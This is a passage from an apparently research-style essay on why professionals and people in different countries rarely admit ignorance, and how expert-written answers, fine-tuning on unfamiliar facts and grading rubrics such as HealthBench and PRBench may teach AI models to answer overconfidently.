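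Patients' expectations may matter more than colleagues'. In interviews, GPs in Britain said that some patients want "black and white answers", and some GPs in New Zealand gave people with back pain a simple label, such as a muscle strain, without being sure of it. *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Alam, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of American doctors in which those who thought more of their patients would react badly to ambiguous information were more inclined to decide for the patient. Under Bicchieri's definition, behaviour also depends on what others expect, but those others follow the same rule. A doctor who hides uncertainty because of patients' expectations might stop as soon as the audience changed.

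Medicine's written rules now favour disclosure, at least in Britain. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to explain to patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. An American court held in 2012 that a doctor could have a legal duty to do so. If British doctors still feel that they shouldn't admit uncertainty, they are following an informal norm that contradicts the Council's guidance.

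Doctors also seem to grow more comfortable with uncertainty over time. In a Finnish survey that Alam and colleagues review, 54% of experienced GPs tolerated uncertainty well, compared with 26% of those who had qualified within the past five years. The survey measured how doctors feel about uncertainty, not whether they reveal it. A review called *Learning to navigate uncertainty in primary care* cites more direct evidence from 594 trainee GPs, who became less reluctant to disclose uncertainty to patients during training. If the profession were steadily teaching its members to conceal doubt, their reluctance should have grown. But senior doctors may also speak more freely because their reputations can survive an admission, as Fox's student supposed, in which case the norm would still discourage junior doctors from admitting doubt.

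### How patients react

Some doctors expect patients to react badly to an admission of ignorance, and they are sometimes right. The results below come from Cox and colleagues, the 2000 study of taped visits, and a review of 19 studies, *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022).

| Who judged the doctor | What the doctor said or did | Result |
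|---|---|---|
| 71 American parents who read about a case of abdominal pain | "Not sure", compared with "most likely" or a list of possible causes | Less trust, and the doctor seemed less competent |
| 550 British patients rating possible phrases | "I don't know", "Let's see what happens" | Less confidence in the doctor |
| The same 550 patients | Consulted a book or computer | Harmless or even reassuring |
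| 4,746 patients of Epstein's 100 doctors | "I don't know", said to an actor | No lower ratings |
| 216 patients at an American clinic | Any expression of uncertainty | More satisfaction, but not independently of the doctor's other behaviour |
| 82 Dutch patients | "Maybe", "probably", "I think" | No link with anxiety |
| 120 people reading scenarios and 69 patients of Swiss GPs | Direct and indirect expressions of uncertainty | Less satisfaction only with female doctors, and only among male patients |

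The clearest penalties appear in studies where people read about a doctor or rated a list of phrases. The studies of real patients are more reassuring but have weaknesses. In Epstein's study, the doctors admitted ignorance to actors, not to the patients who rated them. The ratings show only that doctors who say "I don't know" to an actor aren't generally less popular with their own patients. At the American clinic, the doctors who expressed more uncertainty also gave more information and did more to involve patients, which could account for the higher satisfaction.

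Wording matters here much as it did for Gaertig and Simmons's sports forecasters. Parents reacted badly to a doctor who was "not sure" and better to one who named the most likely causes, although both doctors were equally uncertain. The British patients also objected more to spoken uncertainty than their GPs expected. Patients who had known their doctor longer minded less.

In the Swiss research, the same admission hurt female doctors but not male ones, so profession can't explain the difference. Some male patients may have been more likely to see a woman's doubt as a sign of incompetence. The result needs to be replicated, though, because only some of the 69 filmed patients can have been men who saw a female doctor.

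More recent evidence suggests that patients want to hear about uncertainty even if it troubles them. In a video experiment that Cox and Fritz discuss, patients were slightly more worried by doctors who communicated more uncertainty, but most still preferred to be told. According to the experiment's own report, *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients*, the same disclosure worried some people and reassured others, who took it as a sign of a thorough investigation. Hiding uncertainty can also upset patients. In *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness*, a patient describes her anger at clinicians who would not "come clean" about their uncertainty, which left her and her husband discussing end-of-life care without knowing how ill she was.

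### Experts who don't notice the gap

Doctors can't admit ignorance they don't notice. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer and colleagues, 2013), 118 American physicians were given four written cases, two easier and two harder. They diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly but only 6% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. The study tested calibration, and the physicians had no patient to reassure. Many of them seem to have believed their wrong answers, in which case a more forgiving attitude to "I don't know" would not have made them say it.

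Feeling like an expert can itself lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew terms from fields such as personal finance, including made-up ones such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more familiarity with the made-up terms, even when warned that some terms did not exist. In another experiment, participants who were given an easy geography quiz to make them feel knowledgeable then claimed to know more nonexistent places than other participants did.

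The researchers measured a failure to admit ignorance, but not whether anyone would have disapproved of an admission. Participants rated their own expertise, and the researchers did not recruit them by profession. The quiz result makes a professional norm less necessary as an explanation, since a few minutes of feeling competent were enough to produce the failure.

### Lawyers, executives and forecasters

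Most research on other professions tests calibration. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial to state their minimum goal and how confident they were of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Asking some lawyers to think of reasons they might fail did not improve their calibration. The researchers did not study what the lawyers told their clients or how clients respond to a lawyer who can't predict the outcome.

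Finance chiefs did worse on a different task. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of American stock market returns for *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). The executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges did. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests that colleagues would laugh at a finance chief who gave an honestly wide range, such as −10% to +30%. That would penalize executives for admitting uncertainty, but the survey did not test whether this happens. The executives were answering researchers, so their narrow ranges may have reflected what they believed.

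*Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) found that software developers' ranges for the work a project would need were much too narrow for the confidence they stated. It also found that managers tended to favour developers who gave narrow ranges, which gives a developer who wants to look skilled a reason to understate doubt. This finding concerns the width of estimates, and doesn't show how managers would treat a developer who declined to give one.

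Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that these probabilities closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters were also reasonably well calibrated when they gave ranges for temperature, the same kind of task that the finance chiefs did badly.

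*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. When their probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious, especially on difficult forecasts and those that mattered most to policy. Yet they seldom gave a probability between 40% and 60%, which is the closest a forecast comes to "I don't know". They may usually have known enough to lean one way, or they may have felt that a report shouldn't tell a minister that something is as likely as not. Calibration scores can't show which explanation is right, so even this cautious profession could have a norm against admitting ignorance.

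### Feedback, accountability or culture

These differences might come mostly from feedback rather than professional culture. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of forecasts a year in similar weather. A doctor may never hear back from a patient they misdiagnosed. Fast, frequent feedback would teach people how much to trust their own judgment, whatever their colleagues thought of doubt.

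Feedback explains the weather forecasters' good calibration well, but it doesn't explain the results for the other professions. Lawyers eventually learn how every case ends, but experience did not improve their calibration, perhaps because the result comes long after the prediction and has many possible causes. Finance chiefs were poorly calibrated even though they can look up the stock market's return whenever they like. Intelligence analysts were well calibrated even though they often wait months for an outcome.

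Accountability better explains the analysts' caution. They write for sceptical readers who may hold a confident error against them, which could explain why they were most cautious about the forecasts that mattered most. But accountability helps only if the people in charge reward accuracy. Software developers also answer to managers, and those managers seem to like narrow ranges. An explanation that depends on what managers approve of is not clearly an alternative to professional culture, because norms consist of shared approval and disapproval.

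The format of the work may also matter. Weather forecasters who publish percentages routinely express doubt, so they never have to choose between sounding sure and saying "I don't know". A patient who asks whether the pain is serious usually expects an answer in words rather than a percentage. Nobody has separated these influences by, for example, giving doctors and forecasters the same questions, feedback and audience. The tasks also differ in difficulty, which changes overconfidence by itself, as Moore and Healy showed with their quizzes.

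No common measure exists for ranking professions by how strongly they discourage admitting ignorance. Gerrity's questionnaire is specific to physicians, and a lawyer's confidence of winning can't be measured on the same scale as the width of an executive's forecast range. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give members of each profession equally hard questions from their own field and record their private confidence and how often they said "I don't know". They would also need to ask participants what they believed their colleagues would think of that answer.

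## What experts teach when they write and grade answers for AI

Experts who write answers for a model to imitate teach it a way of speaking as well as facts, and experts who grade the model's answers decide whether a hedge earns or loses points. A norm against admitting ignorance could affect both jobs. But expert answers can make a model overconfident even if the experts don't follow that norm, because the experts and the model don't know the same things.

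### An honest answer that becomes a guess

Suppose a patient asks whether a rare type of pacemaker is safe in an MRI scanner. A cardiologist who has implanted dozens of them writes, "No, it isn't safe." She is right and has no reason to hedge. A developer then trains a model on her answer, although the model's earlier training data contained nothing about this pacemaker.

Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, explains that the model picks up the expert's phrasing and format but doesn't learn why the answer was good. With enough repetition, the model may memorize that this pacemaker is unsafe. It can also learn to give unqualified answers about devices it has no information on. If another patient asks about a different obscure pacemaker, the model may reply "Yes, it's safe" in the cardiologist's confident tone without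 knowing whether it is.

Leo Gao described the problem in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The expert acts on information that the model lacks. Call that information h, which here is whether the pacemaker is safe. A model that imitates the expert as well as it can has to average over the possible values of h:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h)

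Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that an unfamiliar pacemaker is safe, and the cardiologist always says "Yes" when a device is safe and "No" when it isn't. The model will answer "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30%. It will never answer "I'm not sure", because she never did. As Gao points out, this is equivalent to guessing the missing fact and treating the guess as an observation.

A more candid expert would not solve the problem. If the cardiologist gets a question about insulin pumps and writes "I don't know", she teaches the model to say the same, even though it may know the subject well. Gao considers this error less dangerous, but it has the same cause, which is that the expert's answers reflect the limits of her knowledge rather than the model's.

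### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model is trained on answers it can't already produce. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model, short factual questions about places, people and organizations. They asked each question many times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

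The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned the unknown facts, it did worse on other questions, including ones it used to get right. After a short period of training on unknown facts alone, it still answered 96% of the test questions it had originally known best, but after long training it answered only 56%.

In another experiment, the model didn't know half the training facts, and the researchers replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". A model trained on the real answers attempted every test question and got at best 43% right. A model trained with the replacements attempted 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Across all the questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. The researchers could do this only because they had first checked which facts the model knew, and a cardiologist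 writing answers doesn't have that information.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to isolating the manner of the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model from Meta, on three versions of the same trivia questions:

- When every question had its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
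- When "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions, the model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar.
- When the data had just as many "I don't know" answers but they did not track familiarity, the model's use of the phrase did not track familiarity either.

The last result matters most for hiring because it suggests that recruiting experts who say "I don't know" more often would teach a model to use the phrase, but not when to use it. Real experts would probably do somewhat better, because some obscure questions are hard for both the expert and the model. Experts who hide their ignorance would do worse, because the training data would contain no admissions of ignorance and some of the answers in it would be guesses.

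Later research complicates the explanation. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models become overconfident in wrong answers as soon as they start to acquire knowledge, before any expert has written answers for them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts, and they attribute the fall to forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews related work in which newly learned answers became more likely to appear even in irrelevant contexts.

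Gekhman and colleagues suggested that their model learned a habit of answering without knowledge. If the later work is right, the model may also have lost some of the knowledge it had. Forgetting can't easily explain Kang's results, because the way that model responded to unfamiliar questions depended on how other unfamiliar questions were answered in its training data.

These experiments used databases and quizzes rather than answers by professionals, so the answers were a few words long and nobody's reputation was at stake. They show that a model can learn to guess confidently even when the people who supply the answers have no norm against admitting ignorance. They don't show how much a model learns to do this from answers like a physician's three-paragraph reply. Developers can also reduce the problem. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's developers kept the fine-tuning examples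 for Llama 3 in line with what the model already knew.

### Hedges and boosters in instruction data

If experts and other writers rarely express doubt, the datasets that developers use for fine-tuning should show it. Ulmer and colleagues compiled a list of words and phrases that express confidence or doubt, had a linguist check it, and counted how often each appeared in 10,000 examples from each of four datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters, which express confidence, outnumbered hedges, which express doubt, in every dataset except Tülu 3. But in every dataset except Aya, most of the expressions were neutral or ambiguous, so in those three the comparison between boosters and hedges covers only a minority of the expressions.

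A surplus of boosters doesn't show that the writers were overconfident, since the researchers didn't check whether the boosted answers were right. The count also misses plain statements, such as the cardiologist's "No, it isn't safe," which are the most common way of sounding sure. The researchers also didn't separate experts' writing from other people's or from model-generated text, so the counts aren't evidence about professions.

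### What physicians agree on when they grade

Experts who grade answers can directly reward expressions of doubt. Many recent projects have them work with a rubric, a list of written criteria that an answer can meet or fail. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics and includes a theme called "responding under uncertainty".

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the project's 262 physicians, each on whether an answer met one criterion. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and overall the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, in a group labelled "Hedging", which appears to be the uncertainty theme. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for seeking context.

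Physicians therefore agreed fairly well on whether an answer handled uncertainty in the way a criterion described. This does not show that they agreed hedging is good, since a physician who dislikes hedges can still confirm that an answer contains the hedge the criterion requires.

The kind of uncertainty made more difference. In a separate process, physicians had sorted some of the questions by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it:

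| Type of question | Cases on which graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that medicine can't resolve | 13.4% |
| Some uncertainty from missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Genuine gaps in medical knowledge did not cause the graders to disagree. They disagreed roughly twice as often when the patient had left out information, perhaps because a doctor can reasonably respond by asking for it, covering several possibilities, or answering based on the most likely one.

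If some physicians had strong personal habits about uncertainty, those habits might show up as differences between graders. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, compared with 15.8% for the criterion. But the 2.4% measures each physician's overall leniency, so someone who was harsh about hedges and generous about everything else would look average. When the researchers allowed for individual physicians treating particular criteria differently, the share attributed to the criteria fell by half. Those differences in treatment would include a personal dislike of hedging along with every other quirk, and the researchers did not examine the uncertainty criteria separately.

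The researchers also found no two medical specialties that differed reliably in how much graders disagreed. This is weak evidence about professional culture, because a language model had assigned the specialties to the questions, and the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician graded. The comparison also measured only disagreement, so two specialties that were equally united, one for hedging and one against it, would have looked the same.

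### How lawyers and finance professionals score doubt

Scale AI, the data-labelling firm, created a similar test for law and finance. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all had a law degree. The finance professionals had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is:

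score = points for all the criteria it meets ÷ total of the positive points available

For example, a tenant might ask whether she can end her lease early. A shortened, invented rubric might give 10 points for saying that the answer depends on local law, 6 for asking where she lives, and 4 for telling her to look for an early termination clause, and subtract 8 for telling her to stop paying rent. "It depends on local law. Where do you live?" scores 16 of 20 possible points, or 0.8. "Look for a termination clause, and stop paying rent now" scores −4, or −0.2. "I don't know" meets none of the criteria and scores 0, more than the harmful advice but the same as an irrelevant reply.

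Finance and law both have a category called "Handling Uncertainty". In finance, an answer does well if it states its assumptions, proposes clarifying questions or presents alternative scenarios. The definition for law is almost the same, but the scenarios should explain how the law applies to different sets of facts. Law also has a category for risk and ethics, which includes disclaimers where necessary and respect for the limits on practising law without a licence. A lawyer may therefore reward a cautious phrase because of legal liability rather than because the answer is in doubt.

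One company developed both sets of categories, in consultation with experts, and gave them to the people who wrote the criteria, so the similarity between the two definitions doesn't show that lawyers and finance professionals treat doubt alike. The professions' own habits are more likely to appear in the individual criteria and their weights. Akyürek and colleagues report that lawyers used very high and very low weights more often than finance professionals did, but they don't report whether this was true of criteria about uncertainty.

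Both definitions concern gaps in the user's question. Neither covers the case where the question is complete but the model doesn't know the law. The distinction resembles the one Løhre and Teigen tested between "it is uncertain" and "I am uncertain". An expert can anticipate that a tenant will forget to mention where she lives, but it is much harder to anticipate which statutes a model has never learned, for the same reason that the cardiologist couldn't tell which pacemakers the model didn't know.

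### Specific doubt and generic hedging

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) gives a more detailed scale, which separates doubt that helps the reader from doubt that only protects the speaker. Suppose a patient says he has an old pacemaker and asks whether he can have an MRI scan. The descriptions below follow the rubric, but the example answers are invented.

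| Score | What the answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims certainty despite real ambiguity | "Yes, you can have the scan." |
| 2 | Hedges generically | "Please consult a doctor." |
| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty | "I can't tell without knowing which model you have." |
| 4 | Matches confidence to the evidence and separates what is known from what is missing | "Some pacemakers are safe in a scanner and others aren't. I don't know which kind you have." |
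| 5 | Also distinguishes degrees of likelihood and, where relevant, gives a next step | "An old one is less likely to be safe, but some are. Your implant card should name the model, so the clinic can check." |

A bare "I don't know" would probably score 2, because it admits a limit without saying where the limit lies. An annotator could therefore mark it down as uninformative and still give full marks to an answer that contains the same words. The rubric also discourages hedging in emergencies. To get the top score for recognizing one, an answer must direct the patient to the right care without hedging that could affect the outcome. An annotator who marks down "You may want to think about seeing a doctor" as a reply to crushing chest pain does so to protect the patient rather than to enforce a norm against doubt.

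Jiang and colleagues present the scale as a proposal and have not yet tested whether different graders would give the same scores. They based it on earlier research rather than a formal consensus among clinicians, so it is evidence of what three researchers consider good practice, not of how physicians grade when left to themselves.

### Whether rubrics counter experts' habits or record them

As written, these rubrics conflict with the habits of many doctors, who rarely tell patients outright that they have no diagnosis. A physician who would normally reassure a patient has to check whether an answer states its limits when that is one of the criteria. HealthBench's physicians differed only slightly in overall leniency, which is consistent with written criteria restraining individual habits, but nobody has compared the same physicians grading with and without a rubric.

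But experts also write the criteria, and most criteria leave room for their values. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's criteria, and by majority vote the models labeled about 70% normative rather than factual or procedural. A lawyer who is used to giving clients firm answers could award 10 points for "States that the clause is enforceable". An answer explaining that courts have disagreed would earn none of those points, even if it was more accurate.

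In PRBench, a second expert in the field edited each task, and independent experts later endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. Like NVIDIA's filtering of annotators' judgements, this kind of review can catch one lawyer's carelessness but may miss a habit that most lawyers share.

Some grading guidelines leave a model little room to admit ignorance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians in Germany to grade models' answers to exam-style questions as "correct" or "incorrect". Answers that left out necessary information or were too vague to judge counted as incorrect, so "I don't know" would presumably count as incorrect too. The physicians, however, could choose "abstain" if they lacked the expertise to judge. This difference comes from the exam format, and even a physician with no objection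 to "I don't know" would have to grade this way.

Experts' doubt can also disappear after they have expressed it, when a project reduces several opinions to one label. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each labelled. When all five agreed on a finding, three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the others matched it only 63% of the time. A model trained on majority labels would be given the same unqualified label in both cases, even though the panel as a whole was unsure in the second. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, keeps this information by using agreement among physicians to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It also checks whether models' answers reflect the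 uncertainty.

No known study links an expert's profession to how heavily that expert penalizes hedging. HealthBench's graders are all physicians, and PRBench's lawyers and finance professionals worked on different questions with different criteria. To find such a link, researchers would need members of several professions to grade the same matched pairs without a rubric that already specified how much a hedge was worth.

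## How confidence and admitted ignorance vary between countries

To say "I don't know", a person has to notice a gap in their knowledge and be willing to admit it. Countries could differ in either respect. Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared how well people in different countries notice gaps, mostly with quizzes that ask how sure they are of each answer. There is far less research on willingness to admit them, although that is what a national norm against admitting ignorance would affect.

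### The same quiz in Beijing, Michigan and Hokkaido

In the 1960s, the psychologist Lawrence Phillips noticed that Asian students in his American experiments gave different probabilities from the other participants. He and George Wright later found that people from Southeast Asia were more overconfident than British people on general-knowledge questions. The gap appeared whether people answered in English or in their own language, and among managers and clerks as well as students.

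*Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) extended the comparison to China, Japan and the United States. Participants answered two-option questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The Chinese participants were mostly psychology students in Beijing, and the American and Japanese participants were students at the University of Michigan and Hokkaido University. The Chinese and American groups answered the same 29 questions. The Japanese group answered a longer list, from which the researchers drew sets of similar difficulty. Every row of the table except the first and last gives the median participant's figure.

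| | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 44 | 92 |
| Answers that were right | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Overconfidence (average confidence minus share right) | 13.4 points | 7.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Discrimination (average confidence when right minus average when wrong) | 11.7 points | 8.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Participants who beat someone who guesses and always says "50%" | 71% | 64% | 77% |

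The Chinese participants were clearly the most overconfident, and the Japanese were much like the Americans. But the Chinese were better than the Americans at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

These two differences pulled in opposite directions, and the groups ended up about equally accurate overall. The researchers scored each answer by the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who says "90%" scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. The average score breaks down into three parts:

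average score = variation in outcomes − discrimination + miscalibration

The first part depends only on how many answers were right. The discrimination term measures how much the share of right answers differed between confidence levels, and the miscalibration term measures how far each confidence level was from the share of right answers at that level. With each group's answers pooled, the sums are:

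- China: 0.2174 − 0.0205 + 0.0289 = 0.2258
- United States: 0.2189 − 0.0126 + 0.0141 = 0.2204

The Chinese group's miscalibration was twice as large, but its better discrimination made up for about half of the difference. The remaining gap between the groups' scores was small and not statistically significant. Yates and colleagues consider discrimination the more valuable skill, because simple arithmetic can sometimes correct miscalibration. The Chinese group's "100%" answers were right 83% of the time, so a reader can treat "100%" as 83%. No such correction helps if a person is equally confident in right and wrong answers.

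The quiz had no "I don't know" option. The closest a participant could come was to pick an answer and rate it 50%, the same as a coin toss. The Chinese participants gave this rating to about 30% of their wrong answers and rated about 26% as certain. So although they had the worst calibration, they were still quite willing to mark answers as guesses, at least on paper.

In another experiment, 60 students in Beijing and 54 in Michigan estimated 20 quantities, such as the length of a river or the temperature a few days later. For each quantity, they gave a range that they were 98% sure would contain the right figure. The Chinese students' ranges missed it about 56% of the time and the Americans' about 48%. If their confidence had been justified, both groups would have missed about 2% of the time. Both were far too confident, and the difference between them was small by comparison.

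### Whether the difference is real, and what might cause it

Most later studies of general knowledge also found more overconfidence in Asian samples than in Western ones, with Japan as the main exception. Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka found that people in Taiwan and the United States tended to predict the opposite, that Americans would be more overconfident.

One possible explanation is that people use the scale differently. A student in Beijing might write "100%" for the same feeling that a student in Michigan would call "85%". *General Knowledge Overconfidence* (Yates, Lee and Bush, 1997) tested this with wagers, which can reveal how confident someone is without asking for a number. If a woman says she is 90% sure of an answer but would rather bet on a lottery with a 75% chance of winning, her "90%" must overstate her real confidence. If Chinese participants had just been using bigger numbers,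 their bets should have looked like the Americans'. According to Weber and Morris, in *Culture and Judgment and Decision Making*, the national difference also appeared in the wagers, with real goods at stake, so the way people use the scale doesn't fully explain it.

Another explanation is that Chinese schools encouraged students to learn from precedent while American schools trained them to argue, so Chinese students had less practice at finding fault with their own conclusions. Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka asked people to give reasons for or against their quiz answers. Reasons against made up 48% of the total in Japan, 41% in the United States and 24% in China. These figures fit the confidence results, including the Japanese exception. But looking for objections may not itself improve calibration. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked American lawyers to think of reasons they might fail,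 the lawyers' calibration did not improve.

Wright proposed that Asians tend to think in absolutes and Westerners in degrees of certainty. The Chinese participants' many ratings of 50% and 100% seem to support this, but the Japanese results are hard to reconcile with any explanation that covers all of Asia. Yates and colleagues suggested that technologically advanced societies may demand more numerical precision. Weber and Morris add that Turkish participants in one study were as overconfident as Asian ones, which also fits an economic explanation better than an East-West divide. If this explanation is right, results from 1980s China may not apply well to Chinese annotators today.

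None of these explanations involves a norm against admitting ignorance. A student who has never learned to question an answer will state it confidently even if nobody would mind hearing "I don't know".

### Where the pattern breaks down

The pattern depends heavily on what the questions are about. Ye, Liu and Xu reviewed the research in *The Cultural Differences in Overconfidence* (2018) and found that East Asians were consistently more overconfident than Westerners on general-knowledge questions. On questions about real situations, such as the weather, share prices or match results, either Westerners were more overconfident or there was no significant difference. *Overconfidence in memory of brand information* (2001) reports another exception, in which Chinese participants were not overconfident about how accurately they remembered facts about brands. Their confidence also tracked their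 accuracy more closely than Western participants' did, which matches their good discrimination in the 1989 quiz.

Differences in overconfidence between groups can also reflect how hard the quiz was for each group, because people are more overconfident on hard questions. Burns and Luo (*Over/Under Confidence*, 2014) tried to make the groups more comparable by giving the quiz to 774 students at one Australian university. They compared 445 students whose first language was English with 144 whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. On questions with two options, the East Asian-language group was overconfident by 1.6 points and the English group was underconfident by 4.3. On questions with four options, both groups were underconfident, the East Asian-language group by 1.8 points and the English group by 9.4.

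The East Asian-language group gave lower confidence ratings than the English group on both kinds of question. It was still more confident relative to its accuracy, which is the usual finding for East Asians, because it got considerably fewer answers right. Lower accuracy can't explain the 1989 result, since the Chinese participants in that study got slightly more answers right than the Americans.

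Other studies have separated the three errors that Moore and Healy distinguish: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly placing oneself above others, and being too sure of a belief. In *Overconfidence Across Cultures*, Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018) compared participants in the United States and Britain with participants in India and China, then ran a second study in the United States and India. The Indian participants overestimated their performance more, but the other two errors showed no consistent difference between cultures. The same team's conference poster that year, *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, instead reports that people in collectivistic cultures, which stress belonging to a group, were too sure of their beliefs, and that the other two errors showed no systematic difference. Because the two reports disagree about which error varies between cultures, they are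 not a firm basis for predicting how annotators will behave.

Hoffmann and Anwar (2024), in *The Influence of Culture on the Lure of Choice*, even found the opposite of the older pattern. Among 837 people in four countries, Chinese and German participants were less overconfident than Americans. But their measure was crude, since it combined just one question about each kind of overconfidence. For overprecision, they asked people to give a range for the number of McDonald's restaurants in the world and scored only its width, not whether it contained the right number.

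### How money changed the ranking

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, ran an experiment to test how much such results depend on the situation. The participants were 319 students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, and the Canadians were of either European or East Asian descent. They took a maths test and an empathy test, which involved identifying emotions from photographs of eyes. Before and after each test, they predicted how they would rank among other participants at their university.

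Students predicted their rank by distributing ten coins over ten boxes, with one box for each tenth of the ranking. A student who put four coins in the box for the 60th to 69th percentiles and finished in that range could keep those four. Other students used worthless tokens instead. The position of the coins showed how highly students ranked themselves, and the spread showed how sure they were.

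The table shows how many percentile points above their real rank the students, on average, placed themselves. Negative numbers mean they placed themselves too low.

| | European Canadians | East Asian Canadians | Hong Kong Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, before the test, tokens | 10.5 | 11.1 | 6.3 | −2.5 |
| Empathy, before the test, money | 13.7 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Maths, after the test, tokens | −4.0 | −1.3 | 1.4 | −2.9 |
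| Maths, after the test, money | −0.8 | −1.5 | 5.2 | 8.6 |

The Japanese students were modest or accurate with tokens, but with money at stake they were as overconfident as the other groups on the empathy test and the most overconfident after the maths test. A researcher who ran only one of these versions could have concluded that Japanese students are either the most or the least modest of the four groups, depending on the version.

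The students in Hong Kong also spread their coins more widely than the Canadians, so they were less sure of their rank. The researchers had expected the reverse because of the earlier quizzes. The result shows that people who sound too sure of their facts may still be cautious when ranking themselves. It doesn't overturn the quizzes, because ranking oneself among classmates is a different task from judging whether an answer is right.

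A national difference in confidence on a quiz may therefore not carry over to paid annotation work. Muthukrishna and colleagues changed one group's results by replacing tokens with coins, and annotation projects differ from psychology experiments in more ways than that.

### Asking the way to a place that doesn't exist

Asking for street directions tests more directly whether people will say they don't know. Collett and O'Shea (1976), in *Pointing the way to a fictional place*, tested the popular belief that people in the Near East will give a stranger directions even if they don't know the way. They asked people in Iran and England how to get to a place that did not exist. Significantly more Iranians than English people gave directions.

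Collett and O'Shea suggest that the two countries differed in their values, and they report experimental evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that Iranians were more inclined to play tricks on strangers. A difference in values could involve several motives, most obviously politeness. In a society that values helping strangers, a person might feel it is rude to send a visitor away with nothing. Such a person would dislike refusing to help but have no objection to admitting ignorance itself.

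Researchers could separate these two motives by giving people a polite way to admit ignorance. For example, the visitor could ask, "Do you know the way, or should I ask at that shop?" Someone who only wants to help can point to the shop, while someone ashamed of not knowing would still be tempted to invent a route. Until researchers observe such a difference, the experiment is at least as good evidence for a norm about helping as for a norm about ignorance.

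Some people may also have sincerely believed they knew the place, perhaps because they confused it with one that sounded similar. In a study by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, participants claimed to know nonexistent places after an easy quiz had made them feel knowledgeable, even though no stranger had asked them for help.

The distinction matters because annotators judge answers instead of giving directions themselves. An annotator who dislikes turning strangers away might mark down a chatbot's bare "I don't know" but approve of "I don't know, but your local library has the records." An annotator who finds the admission shameful would mark down both. The experiment took place half a century ago, before the Iranian revolution, and both countries have changed a great deal since.

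### "Nobody can answer that question"

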